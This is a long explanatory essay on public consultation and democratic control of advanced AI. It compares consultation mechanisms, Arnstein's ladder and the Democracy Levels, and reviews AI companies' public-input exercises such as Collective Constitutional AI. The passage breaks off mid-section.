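# Democratic control of advanced AI: what public consultation can mean in practice, and whether it can be separated from a political agenda

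## What is democratic control of advanced AI, and what is the objection to it?

Democratic control of advanced AI means that the public can make and enforce decisions about the most capable AI systems, either directly or through representatives who answer to it. These decisions range from fairly small ones, such as whether a chatbot should criticise politicians, to whether anyone should build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all tasks. Consultation is weaker because the company or government that asks for the public's views still makes the decision itself.

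Campaigners, governments, political theorists and the heads of AI companies now all argue that the public should have a say in advanced AI, though they often mean different things by this. Critics object that programmes to give the public a say can advance a political agenda, a set of contested aims about how to run society, while their organisers present them as neutral procedure.

### Who decides now

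A small number of companies develop frontier AI, the most capable systems at a given time. Their executives decide what to train, when to release it and how it should behave. Some companies set out the intended behaviour in a model constitution, a written statement that they use in training. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a new one in January 2026. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore points out that a small internal team wrote it, with input from the model and a few outside experts.

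Investors also influence these decisions. Lazar and Pascal (2024), in *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?*, argue that once investors have put tens of billions of dollars into a company, they will end up setting its agenda whatever its corporate structure. Their only evidence is the crisis at OpenAI in late 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days. One case is weak support for a general rule, although the financial incentive is clear.

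Governments act on the companies from outside. They can pass laws, attach conditions to the systems that their ministries and armed forces buy, and use export rules to decide which foreign firms may obtain advanced chips. In the United States, President Donald Trump and six AI firms took a prominent but much softer step on 29 September 2026, when they signed an accord on "super intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reduces the terms to pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

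The next morning, the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and antitrust agency, disclosed that it was already investigating several of the signatories. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) interprets these events as a handful of executives and officials settling high-stakes questions in private, without a legislative choice, transparent process or public vote. Meanwhile, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up their own body to coordinate safety testing and incident reports. They say they have modelled it on the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, but Austin notes that it lacks the federal oversight the brokers' body has.

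The complaint is slightly overstated. Americans elected Trump and can vote against his party, so an accountable representative did take part. The larger problem is that the accord is voluntary, so neither voters nor Congress can enforce it.

Public opinion leans against the pace these decisions have set. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late September 2026 poll by the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a University of Chicago research institute. The poll interviewed 2,140 US adults from a randomly recruited panel, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Asked which party would handle AI better, 23% named the Democrats, 21% named the Republicans, and 39% said they could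 trust neither. This distrust may help explain the interest in new procedures, since many people who want a different course do not expect party politics to deliver it.

Company leaders also use the language of democracy. On 25 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, and wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) answered that Amodei's company is racing to build machines that replace people: "No one voted for this, nor would they if given the chance." No one did vote for this, but Lovely is guessing about how people would vote. People can think AI is moving too fast without wanting to reject it, and about half of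 respondents in the same AP-NORC poll rated promoting technological innovation as extremely or very important (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

### Four meanings of "democratic AI"

Much of the confusion comes from the word itself, which speakers use for at least four different things.

**Wide access to AI tools.** Stability AI let anyone download and modify its image generator, Stable Diffusion, under the motto "AI by the people, for the people". Here "democratic" means roughly "widely available", as in "democratising the 3D printer". Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) found in *Democratising AI* that AI companies applied the term to the use of AI, its development, its profits and its governance. Only governance concerns who makes the decisions, while the other three concern sharing AI or its profits more widely, which can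 conflict with what the public wants.

Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs. Few people outside pharmaceutical research would gain much from having it, and someone could use it to find new toxins for chemical weapons. If the public could decide, it might well restrict the tool, in which case more democracy would mean less access. Seger and colleagues conclude that using "democratisation" to mean access tacitly assumes that a democratic process would have chosen to make the technology widely available. They suggest saying "broad accessibility" instead. *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms* (2022) makes a related criticism of researchers who call their work democratic because it involves voting methods or open-source code.

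Democratic control can mean public influence on how models behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, gathered principles from roughly 1,000 Americans and trained a model on those principles. Such exercises bear on alignment, the work of making an AI system act on intended values, because engineering alone does not determine whose values those are.

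Democratic control of advanced AI can mean public power over whether and how anyone builds it. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) wants a citizens' assembly to consider the speed of development. A citizens' assembly is a group chosen by lot to mirror a population, which hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations.

"Democratic" AI can mean **AI built by democratic countries**. *Artificial intelligence and the past, present and future of democracy* describes AI as "a key component in the contest between authoritarian and democratic rule". People who say the United States must stay ahead of China so that democracies set the terms use the word this way. This sense requires no public involvement, so an American model would qualify even if no American outside the company had any influence on it. The argument can even be used against a majority that wants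 to go slower. Trump has opposed a slowdown, arguing that China would gain an advantage.

People switch between these meanings, sometimes within a sentence. For example, in OpenAI's April 2026 statement *Our principles*, Altman (2026) promises under one heading both to give everyone access and to have key decisions made "via democratic processes". The dispute over democratic control is mainly about influence on how models behave and power over whether and how companies build them. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) make a similar pairing in *Democratic AI is Possible*, arguing that democratising AI takes both democratic governance and democratic alignment. Wide access and national origin matter here chiefly because people can present an arrangement as democratic in one sense when it is democratic only in another.

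### Input and control

Lazar and Pascal acknowledge that public input has already improved some AI systems, but they argue that "democratic inputs are not the same as democratic control" because whoever accepts inputs must already control the agenda. The sponsor of a consultation (the company, government or group that commissions it and receives its result) decides which matters are open before the public is consulted. Their example is the choice of training data. What a company collects and filters out affects everyone who uses the model, and here the public interest can predictably conflict with investors' returns. A company can invite comment on a chatbot's tone for years without ever raising the question of training data.

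In 2023, OpenAI offered grants for prototypes of a "democratic process" to answer questions about AI behaviour, such as when an AI system should criticise public figures and how it should represent disputed views. The company said that the experiments were not, at least for now, meant to bind its decisions. The political scientist Henry Farrell, in *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, observes that AI companies found these questions troublesome and would be glad to hand them over. The questions did not cover who decides on releasing new versions or who gets the money.

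Better sampling would not fix this, because even a perfectly representative panel may provide excellent input without giving the public any control. Farrell draws on the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, who distinguished resembling people from acting for them. A group that mirrors the population can give accurate information about what the population thinks, but nobody authorised it to make commitments for anyone else, and it does not report back to the public afterwards. The sponsor can ignore its conclusions if they are inconvenient.

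Two practical tests of a public consultation are whether the public can raise a question the sponsor would rather avoid, and whether the sponsor has to act on an unwelcome answer. Most legislatures also set their own agendas and often ignore petitions, but voters can replace the legislators. A company's users can switch to another product, which gives them less power over the company than voters have over legislators. People who have never used the product but live with its effects lack even that option.

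### The objection

Critics see a problem with public consultation even when the sponsor does everything it reasonably can by picking a serious question, recruiting a good sample and promising to act on the result. They raise the same objection whether the sponsor is a company, a ministry or a campaign group.

1. Someone must choose the question, the participants and the use of the result.
2. Each of these choices makes some outcomes more likely than others, and no way of choosing is neutral among all of them.
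3. The people who make the choices therefore influence the outcome in a way that the participants and the wider public do not.
4. Calling the result "democratic" or "technical" hides that influence, so that people accept as the public's will, or as a plain necessity, an aim they would have contested had someone argued for it openly.
5. A programme of democratic control can therefore advance a contested political agenda under the appearance of neutral procedure.

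Critics call the hidden aim the "payload" and the whole operation laundering. The sponsor stands to gain legitimacy, which gives people who disagree with a decision a reason to accept it. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, the writer Andy Masley expresses a broader suspicion that people who invoke democracy are usually bringing in general rules about how to govern society without spelling out what those rules imply.

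Polling from autumn 2026 shows how much the choice of question can affect the result. Besides the AP-NORC figure of 64%, Austin cites a poll in which 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction so that safeguards could be put in place, and another in which 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". A campaigner for strict rules would naturally pick the question that produced 86%. Someone who wanted to show division could ask instead about competition with other countries, where Labow reports sharper differences between the parties. Each question is fair, but each would make a different headline. Pollsters still can't produce any result they want, since clear majorities favoured caution in all three polls despite the different wording.

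The word "technical" can also hide a value judgement. A standards body that sets the tests a model must pass before release has to decide how much risk is acceptable and for whose benefit. Seger and colleagues list acceptable risk thresholds among the hard value questions on which people will differ by culture and circumstance. Engineers can measure how often a safeguard fails, but deciding how often is too often is a value judgement. A document that reports both as engineering findings presents that judgement as a fact.

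A definition of democratic AI can include a political goal. In *When is AI democratic?*, Nasi (2026) defines AI as democratic when it redistributes power and makes power relations more symmetrical. Many people who believe in elections and majority rule do not share that goal, and by this standard a system they had voted for could still count as undemocratic. Nasi says openly that the definition comes from the theory of participatory democracy, which seeks to spread power across all areas of social life, so readers can reject the definition if they disagree with the theory. The objection applies when someone uses such a definition without stating the theory behind it.

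Steps 1 to 3 are hard to deny, but they apply equally to a parliament or a referendum, where someone drafts the bill or words the question. On their own, they would count against every collective decision. The case against programmes of democratic control in particular therefore depends on step 4, the claim that the label conceals something from people who would otherwise object.

### Three charges that critics run together

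Critics often say "this is not really democratic" and leave it there. They may be making any of three accusations, which need different evidence.

One objection is that consultation changes nothing, because the sponsor asks for people's views and then does what it was going to do anyway. Lovely attacks companies' talk of democracy on these grounds. Whether the objection holds depends on what the sponsor did afterwards and whether it had committed itself beforehand to act on the results, not on the quality of the sample.

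A different accusation is that the exercise is biased, perhaps unintentionally, because the question, the choice of participants or the briefing material tilted the answer. Seger and colleagues warn that open participatory processes generally attract self-selected respondents, who may differ from everyone else, so the results have only a weak claim to represent the public. Evidence of bias would come from checking whether a different wording or sample changes the result.

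The remaining accusation concerns motive. A sponsor may run a fair consultation and fully intend to respect the result, yet still want a particular outcome. The blogger Michael Dickens (2026) opens *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties* by saying that the world should pause frontier AI development, and later wishes that people could vote on whether companies may build unsafe superintelligence. Presumably he expects to like the result. Suppose he commissioned a citizens' assembly on the question, with members drawn by lot and capable advocates on both sides. His hopes alone would not make its verdict wrong, but they would give outsiders a reason to check the question and the briefing papers carefully, and to ask whether he would publish a verdict in favour of building. Nearly everyone who pays for a consultation wants something from it, so disqualifying interested sponsors would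 leave almost none.

Farrell is one of the harshest critics of the company exercises, but he doesn't think they are simply hypocritical. He reports meeting many people at workshops and conferences who sincerely believe in the exercises and struggle within their companies to get resources for them. He thinks the profit motive explains why companies carry out so little of what these people propose, but not why they propose it.

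The remedies for these charges can also conflict. Making the result binding would fix an empty exercise, but if the exercise is biased, its slanted question would then shape a decision instead of only producing a misleading report.

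## What forms can consultation take, and how much power does each give?

Companies and governments can consult the public about AI in many ways, from a web form to a binding vote. The table compares seven of them. Its figures for the deliberative poll and the citizens' assembly are averages from *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* (2020), a study of 289 cases up to October 2019 by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies.

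| Mechanism | Who takes part | Who writes the question | What comes out | Whom it binds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open written consultation | Anyone who chooses to reply | The sponsor | Comments and a summary | Nobody | Weeks to collect replies, longer to analyse them |
| Representative survey | A random sample, often 1,000 or more | The sponsor or pollster | Percentages | Nobody | Minutes per person, days or weeks overall |
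| Polis | Anyone with the link, or an invited sample | The sponsor sets the topic, participants write most statements | A map of opinion groups and of what they agree on | Nobody, unless the sponsor promises otherwise | Minutes per person, days or weeks overall |
| Deliberative poll | A random sample, on average 226 people | The sponsor and organisers | Opinions before and after discussion | Usually nobody | 1.6 days of meetings |
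| Citizens' assembly | On average 90 people, chosen by lot | Usually a government or parliament | Detailed recommendations | Usually nobody | 18.8 days of meetings over 47 weeks |
| Referendum | Every eligible voter who turns out | A government, parliament or petitioners | Yes or no | The state, where the law makes the result binding | Minutes to vote, after months of campaigning |
| Ordinary legislation | Elected representatives | Ministers and legislators | A law | Everyone in the jurisdiction, companies included | Months to years |

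### How the mechanisms work

In an open written consultation, the sponsor publishes a proposal or a list of questions and anyone may reply. Governments usually define the issues, set the questions and manage the process themselves (OECD, 2022). People who respond to open calls are disproportionately older, male, well educated, affluent, white and urban. Comment periods also favour established organisations, which have staff to write submissions. The number of replies is therefore a poor guide to public opinion, but their content can still be useful. In 2018 São Paulo officials asked people what was wrong with the city's online services portal. About 320 took part, and the share of users who gave up on the site was 30% lower after it was rebuilt.

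A representative survey addresses the problem of who answers by drawing a random sample, as AP-NORC did for its poll on the pace of AI. The people who fill in an open online questionnaire are not a random sample, however many of them there are. But even in a representative survey, respondents answer alone, in minutes, and choose from the options on the form. If they have never considered a question, such as which tests a model should pass before release, some of their answers will be guesses.

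Polis is open-source software for mapping opinion online. The sponsor sets a topic and usually supplies a few opening statements. Each participant sees short statements one at a time, votes agree, disagree or pass, and can add new statements for others to vote on. Participants can't reply to each other, which leaves little room for quarrels. The software groups people who vote alike and picks out statements that win agreement across the groups.

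Suppose 1,000 participants split into a group of 800 and a group of 200. One statement has the support of 95% of the large group and 10% of the small one, which makes 78% overall. Another has the support of 70% of each group. An ordinary count ranks the 78% statement first, while a ranking that rewards agreement across groups puts the 70% statement first. Polis's designers chose the second method, so a minority can count for more on Polis than in a poll.

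Polis participants have more influence over the agenda than survey respondents because they write most of the statements, though the sponsor still picks the topic and can remove statements. Ovadya (2023), in *Reimagining Democracy for AI*, suggests running such systems several times in sequence to approximate deliberation among very large numbers of people. The philosopher Bernard Reber is more sceptical. In *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2025), he argues that platforms on which people express themselves very briefly produce an engineers' democracy, with better surveys but little deliberation. Reber has a stake in this because he helps to direct a research project with Make.org, which builds its own civic platforms. He is right, though, that voting on a statement is different from responding to an argument.

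A deliberative poll adds discussion to a survey. A random sample answers a questionnaire, reads briefing material, talks in small groups, questions experts, then answers the same questionnaire again. The organisers report how opinions changed. Participants never draft anything together, which is Reber's main complaint about the method. The result can still matter a great deal if a government has decided to respect it. In 2017, South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. Participants favoured finishing them, and the government went ahead, although President Moon Jae-in had campaigned to scrap the project.

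Members of a citizens' assembly write proposals. Organisers invite between 2,000 and 30,000 randomly chosen people, then hold a second lottery among those who accept, so that the final group matches the population by age, gender, location and social background. Some self-selection remains because people can decline the invitation, but paying members and providing childcare reduce it. The members hear from experts and affected groups, take submissions from the public, weigh the options with trained facilitators and vote on recommendations, often with a minority report attached.

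The averages in the table come from only six assemblies, all in Canada and Ireland, because the OECD reserves the name for the longest processes. Its study includes far more citizens' juries, which on average bring together 34 people for about four days. Someone who proposes "an assembly" on AI may mean either kind of process. In most cases for which the OECD had data, public authorities accepted at least half the recommendations. But accepting a recommendation is easier than carrying it out, and authorities that commission such processes are probably more willing than most to listen.

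An assembly's recommendation can also lead to a binding vote. Ireland's assembly of 2016 to 2018, which could not change the constitution itself, recommended ending the constitution's near-total ban on abortion. Parliament then called a binding referendum, and voters approved the change. Other referendums are only advisory in law, such as the British vote of 2016 on leaving the European Union, although ministers treated that result as an instruction.

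Referendum voters can only accept or reject a text that someone else wrote, and few have time to study it. To help voters, parts of the United States have tried the Citizens' Initiative Review, in which about 22 citizens spend four or five days examining a ballot measure and then write a statement of key facts for all voters.

Ordinary legislation is slow, and most people take part in it only indirectly. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. But of the seven mechanisms, only legislation and a binding referendum can compel an unwilling company to comply.

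### Arnstein's ladder

The word "nobody" appears often in the table's column on whom the result binds. Sherry Arnstein, a former adviser on citizen participation at the US housing department, thought this was the main thing to ask about any such exercise. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, took the ways in which American officials involved poor residents in federal programmes and ranked them by how much power the residents had over the outcome. Her ladder has eight rungs:

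1. Manipulation: officials put residents on advisory committees to win their support.
2. Therapy: officials treat residents' complaints as a personal problem that needs a cure.
3. Informing: officials tell residents about their rights and options, with no channel for a reply.
4. Consultation: officials ask for opinions and promise nothing.
5. Placation: residents advise, sometimes from seats on a board, and officials keep the right to decide.
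6. Partnership: residents negotiate with officials.
7. Delegated power: residents hold most of the decision-making seats.
8. Citizen control: residents run the programme.

Arnstein called rungs 1 and 2 nonparticipation, rungs 3 to 5 tokenism, and rungs 6 to 8 citizen power. By her definitions, open consultations and surveys are on rung 4. Most citizens' assemblies reach only rung 5, because the government may still reject their advice.

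Her examples show how much consultations on the same rung can differ. At a meeting in New Haven, officials presented a finished funding proposal to a hostile crowd and called for a show of hands on items such as a health clinic. An observer compared this to "asking who favors motherhood". In Denver, planners had assumed that people who paid high prices at local shops needed consumer education. Residents explained that the shops also gave credit and cashed their welfare cheques, so the planners dropped the classes and worked on new sources of credit instead. Residents had no power to insist on changes in either city, and the Denver plan changed because the planners were willing to listen.

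Arnstein also describes surveys in which poor mothers said they most wanted small playgrounds. She thought they had asked for something modest because they assumed nothing bigger was available. If they had known free health insurance was possible, they might have ranked playgrounds lower. People who answer a company's questions about a chatbot's tone may also assume they can't ask for anything bigger.

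Arnstein acknowledged that the ladder treats officials and residents as single blocs, which they are not, and that describing real life might take 150 rungs. She also acknowledged that it leaves out how hard it is to organise a representative and accountable group of residents. A small clique that seized control of a neighbourhood programme could therefore be placed on the top rung. Like Nasi's definition of democratic AI, the ladder has a political aim, because Arnstein defined participation as the redistribution of power to people who lack it.

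### The Democracy Levels

Ovadya and colleagues built a similar scale for AI, called the Democracy Levels, drawing on Arnstein and on the automation levels for self-driving cars. It measures how far a company or government has handed a particular kind of decision to a democratic process, and a company can be at different levels for different decisions. Their running example is a set of rules on how far an AI system may try to persuade people.

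- Level 0: the company writes the persuasion rules alone.
- Level 1: the company consults the public when it likes, on a question it has chosen, and interprets the answer as it sees fit. To move up from level 0, it has to let some public process inform the decision.
- Level 2: the public process produces rules that the company can use as written. They take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them through a procedure, or on criteria, that it fixed beforehand. The test is what happens if the company does nothing. At level 1 the public's view then has no effect, and at level 2 it becomes the rule.
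- Level 3: the company loses its veto. It can set the rules aside only if they fall outside the question it asked or if an agreed process finds them infeasible.
- Level 4: the company no longer chooses when to ask. It has promised that a certain event, such as the planned deployment of a new model, will start a binding process automatically.
- Level 5: democratic bodies that check one another also decide when and how such processes run.

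Anthropic's 2023 exercise arguably reached level 1. Ovadya and colleagues think the exercise could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had fixed in advance how it would edit, accept or reject the public's principles, and level 3 if it had made a binding promise to adopt them.

A higher level of consultation does not necessarily let the public choose the question. At levels 2 and 3, the company still defines the task. The public controls the process only at level 5, and even then only within an area that someone marked out earlier. Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium, has a public-sector version of this arrangement. A standing council of 24 citizens picks topics and convenes separate citizens' panels to deliberate on them.

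Whoever judges feasibility under the level 3 exception will depend heavily on the company's own engineers, who usually know best what its systems can do.

The level also doesn't measure whether the people who received the power represent anyone. Meta's Oversight Board, a panel of outsiders that reviews the company's decisions on individual posts, operates at level 4 when its rulings bind Meta and at level 1 when it advises on general policy. Meta never designed the board to represent the public. Ovadya and colleagues therefore add separate checks on whether participants are representative and well informed, whether the company can legally bind itself, and whether outside watchdogs are paying attention. They warn that a high level combined with a poor process can lock in a bad decision.

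They also offer a questionnaire to help companies and governments choose a level. Many of its questions concern the public interest, but one asks whether a democratic process offers an opportunity for "decreased criticism or consequences". A company that moved to level 3 for that reason would still give up real power. At level 1 it could get the same benefit without giving up any power, which is what critics of laundering fear.

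Ovadya and colleagues argue that regulation is necessary but not enough, because it is slow, companies are closer to the technical facts, and some governments are themselves undemocratic. This is a fair case for having both regulation and public consultation by companies, but it doesn't show how to stop a company from breaking a level 3 promise. That takes a contract, a corporate charter or a law that a court will enforce.

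### One decision, three mechanisms

Suppose a company's chatbot refuses to give medical advice to users under 18 and suggests they see a doctor, and the company is considering relaxing this rule.

The company could hold an open consultation, posting a draft rule and inviting comments for six weeks. Doctors' associations, children's charities and some worried parents reply, staff write a summary, and the company adopts its draft with small changes or none. This is level 1. The public can point out a mistake and perhaps embarrass the company if it ignores a good objection.

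At level 2, the company could instead commission a citizens' assembly and announce beforehand that it will adopt the members' rule as written unless an independent medical panel finds it dangerous. After several weekends with paediatricians and teenagers, the members decide that the chatbot may explain symptoms, contraception and what to do in an emergency, but may not suggest doses and should not notify parents. The company dislikes the part about parents but cannot remove it without breaking a public promise. The public writes the rule, but it cannot decide whether the company may keep records of children's health questions, because the company did not ask about that. The rule also does not bind competitors.

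A legislature could also deal with the records by passing a law, which would cover every company that serves children in the country and could impose fines. But a voter who cares about this issue has very little influence over the wording. She picks a representative every few years, mostly on other grounds, and lobbyists will follow the bill more closely than she can. The assembly gives about a hundred people much more control over the wording than a law gives almost any voter, but its rule binds only one company and is more weakly enforced.

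Children are the people most affected, but their chance to take part depends on the mechanism. Most countries do not let them vote, and polls of adults leave them out. They can reply to an open consultation, though few would. An assembly could recruit some teenagers by lot if its organisers thought to include them.

### Where the public could decide during development

A rule about medical advice governs a finished product, but developers make many of the choices that shape its behaviour much earlier. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, go through the development of an AI system and identify the points at which people affected by it could take a collective decision. The medical chatbot can illustrate them:

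- Authorising the use. People could decide whether anyone should build a medical chatbot for children at all, or set conditions that it must meet before release.
- Data. Few people have views on individual documents, but they may care about the mix, for example how much should come from medical journals and how much from internet forums. They could also decide together whether developers may use patient records, a choice that data protection law mostly leaves to each patient.
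- Labelling. Developers pay people to mark examples, say as harmful or acceptable. If the markers disagree, the developer can record only the majority's view or preserve the split.
- Architecture. The technical design affects energy use and how well anyone can explain the system's answers. The public could choose among designs that are capable of the task, or veto some of them.
- Training objectives. Someone has to decide how much worse it is to miss an emergency than to send a healthy child to hospital.
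- Fine-tuning. Developers adjust the model to follow chosen values, such as the principles in a constitution. People could elect a set of principles much as voters elect a committee, so that minorities get some of theirs included.
- Evaluation. Once the system exists, someone has to judge whether it has met the conditions for release.
- Behaviour after release. People could decide which live sources the chatbot may consult and which principles should constrain its answers.

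Bachmann and colleagues match each point with existing voting methods. To set a numerical condition, for example, they suggest taking the median. Suppose five people say the highest acceptable rate of dangerous answers per 10,000 is 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20. The mean is 6 and the median is 3. If the last person exaggerates and says 100, the mean rises to 22 but the median stays at 3, so that person gains nothing by exaggerating.

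Their list shows that most consultation by AI companies has been narrow, largely concerning the values in fine-tuning. They also observe that developers can easily cite technical requirements to disregard public opinion about architecture. Some of those appeals will be correct, since a design has to work. Most people also have no opinion on technical details such as batch sizes.

The proposal is still far from practice. Bachmann and colleagues have not tried any of these procedures on a real system, and they leave open who counts as affected and how to learn non-experts' preferences. They want a separate authorisation for every use of a general-purpose model, which could mean thousands of votes. They also say that the weight given to different groups should be decided democratically, but somebody would have to choose who takes part in that decision too.

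### An AI system as a voting rule

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of combining individual preferences into a collective decision. Bachmann and colleagues use it to judge a finished AI system from the outside. Just as an election rule takes in ballots and returns a winner, they treat the system as a function f that takes in a user's question X and the preferences P₁, …, Pₙ of n affected people or groups, and returns an answer Y, so that f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y.

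One example is a chatbot that advises school pupils on university courses. Education authorities want it to cover public and private institutions, parents' associations want it to mention scholarships, and eight universities each want to be featured prominently. When a pupil who likes video games asks what to study, any answer will satisfy some of these groups more than others, which raises the question of whether the chatbot balances their demands reasonably.

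The company that builds the system is not one of the n groups, because it chooses f. Many current systems treat every group equally only because they have no way to take in any group's preferences, so the answer depends on X alone.

One criterion that Bachmann and colleagues borrow from social choice theory, participation, requires that nobody get a worse result, by their own standards, because they stated a preference. Familiar voting rules can violate it. Suppose 15 people rank three policies on medical advice for minors: refuse, give general information, or give full advice.

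| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Full advice | General information | Refuse |
| 5 | General information | Refuse | Full advice |
| 6 | Refuse | General information | Full advice |

The policy with the fewest first choices drops out, and each vote for it goes to that voter's second choice. Here that policy is full advice. Its four votes go to general information, which then beats refusal by nine to six.

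Now suppose two more people vote, ranking full advice first, general information second and refusal last. Full advice and refusal have six first choices each, and general information has five, so general information drops out. Its five votes go to refusal, which beats full advice by eleven to six. The two newcomers get their least favourite policy, and would have had a better result if they had not voted.

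A chatbot could fail in a similar way. A university that asks for a prominent place might trigger a filter against self-promotion and be dropped from answers that would otherwise have included it. Bachmann and colleagues propose running a system on many test questions, with and without each group's input, and counting how often the input leaves that group worse off. This requires judging which answer a group would prefer, and they expect machine-learning models to make many of those judgements, so the models' errors would affect the score. A system could also pass every test even if the company had left out important groups.

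### Constitutions that citizens keep revising

Even a good way of combining preferences needs repeating, because opinions and AI systems both change. In 2023 Ovadya suggested that an AI company, or several together, could convene a representative group every quarter to update their models' constitutions. A more detailed proposal followed three years later. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, describe a procedure for models that a country develops for itself, with Denmark as their example. It works roughly as follows:

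1. Drafters write a first version from existing material, with Danish and European law as the minimum. They can also draw on professional ethics and on a 2016 survey of the values of 300,000 Danes. Each provision comes with its source and the reason for including it.
2. Citizens propose new provisions or challenge existing ones.
3. A joint committee of developers and citizens deliberates and decides.
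4. The committee marks each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. Underdetermined means that the constitution deliberately leaves the matter open, for instance because countries' laws conflict.
5. Developers train the model on the document and decide how it should handle contested provisions. It might present several views, follow the main text by default, or pass the question to a person.
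6. The committee reviews the contested provisions at fixed intervals, and the cycle returns to step 2.

The contested label is the most original part. A provision can receive it only if the disagreement persists after an informed discussion, is shared by a recognisable group rather than a few individuals, and concerns values, since evidence could settle a dispute about facts. The minority's wording then appears beside the majority's in the document, with equal standing. The same committee drafts both so that the minority's version is no worse written. Anyone can see from the record whether one group is repeatedly in the minority, and ask whether another group has captured the process.

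Beltoft and colleagues use Arnstein's ladder to describe their own plan. They rank citizens' suggestions as tokenism and say that resolving conflicts requires a body with real delegated authority. Citizens' power would therefore depend on the committee.

They tested the procedure only in a computer simulation, with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50, half developers and half citizens drawn by lot. Over 100 rounds, some citizens tried to insert harmful provisions or to swamp the committee with false claims of disagreement. The process counted as robust if, in at least 95% of runs, no more than a tenth of the adopted provisions were harmful. It met this standard with up to 55% bad actors when they pushed harmful provisions and up to 80% when they flooded the committee with claims. Even with no bad actors, the committee could not keep up. On average, 465 items were still waiting at the end,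 and only 77% of the harmless proposals had made it into the document.

These thresholds depend on two generous assumptions: every developer on the committee is honest, and every provision in the simulation is either harmful or harmless. The second leaves out the disputes over values that the contested label is meant to handle. When at least three-quarters of citizens were bad actors, a committee with developers in a quarter of its seats let the constitution fill up with harmful provisions. When developers held three-quarters of the seats, they kept harmful provisions out, because they could outvote the citizens on everything.

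## What changed when AI companies consulted the public?

Public consultation has so far changed a few sentences in the documents that guide AI companies' chatbots. The best-documented exercises all concerned how a model should behave, not whether the company should build or release it.

| Exercise | Who answered | What they did | How organisers combined the answers | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
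| Democratic Inputs, OpenAI, 2023 | People recruited by ten outside teams | Tried out different kinds of consultation | Each team used its own method | A permanent team inside OpenAI |
| Moral graph, Meaning Alignment Institute, 2023 | 500 Americans | Described values for difficult conversations and judged which were wiser | A network built from their judgements | A research method |
| Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 US adults | Voted on rules for a chatbot and wrote new ones | Kept rules that both main opinion groups supported | An experimental model, and one principle in Claude 3 |
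| Collective alignment, OpenAI, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Ranked possible answers to sensitive prompts | A model compared the rankings with the Model Spec, then staff reviewed proposals | Clearer wording on political content |

### OpenAI's grants and the moral graph

The ten teams that won OpenAI's Democratic Inputs grants tried methods ranging from deliberative polls to community-led red teaming, in which people try to make an AI system misbehave. One team, Inclusive.AI, gave participants voting tokens to spread across many statements, so they could show how strongly they felt as well as which side they took.

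Many teams found that participants' opinions often changed, even from day to day. In its review of the programme, OpenAI suggested that a good process should go deep enough to identify people's more stable values and run often enough to detect real changes. The teams also struggled to reach people across the digital divide, which can skew the results. Both problems are reasons not to treat a single online survey, including the one OpenAI ran two years later, as the settled will of the public.

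The grants produced prototypes that OpenAI was free to ignore. Their lasting result inside the company was a team called Collective Alignment. In a talk about the team's work, OpenAI staff asked whose values AI should reflect and who should get to decide. The company's later exercises have dealt almost entirely with the first question.

One grant went to the Meaning Alignment Institute, a research group that wanted to know whether people with opposing politics could agree on how a chatbot should give advice. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, describe a trial with a representative sample of 500 Americans. Participants considered three deliberately divisive requests, one of them from a Christian girl who was thinking about having an abortion. The process worked like this:

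1. A chatbot interviewed each participant about how to respond to the girl. It steered people away from slogans and asked what they would pay attention to when advising her, then summarised the answer as a "values card".
2. Participants read about someone who had moved from relying on one value to relying on another, and voted on whether that person had become wiser.
3. The researchers turned the votes into a network, the moral graph, with arrows pointing from each value to the ones that participants thought wiser.

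Republicans and Democrats came to agree on which values should guide the chatbot's answer about abortion. Some of the highest-ranked values came from women who had sought advice about an abortion, although the organisers had not identified anyone as an expert. About 89% of participants thought the final graph of values was fair, even if their own value had not ranked highest.

This is a real achievement, but it doesn't show that Republicans and Democrats agree about abortion. Someone who wants to ban abortion and someone who wants to keep it legal can both want a frightened girl to have a patient, honest conversation. The researchers reached agreement partly by asking people to look past their positions, which is reasonable when the question is how a chatbot should talk. That approach would work much less well for decisions that require choosing between positions, such as whether a company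 may release a model.

### Anthropic trains a model on the public's rules

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project went further and trained a model on what the public wrote. Their aim, according to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), was to explore how democratic processes can influence AI development. They used Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model judges and revises its own answers against written principles such as "choose the response that is most respectful". Training with a different list of principles produces a somewhat different model.

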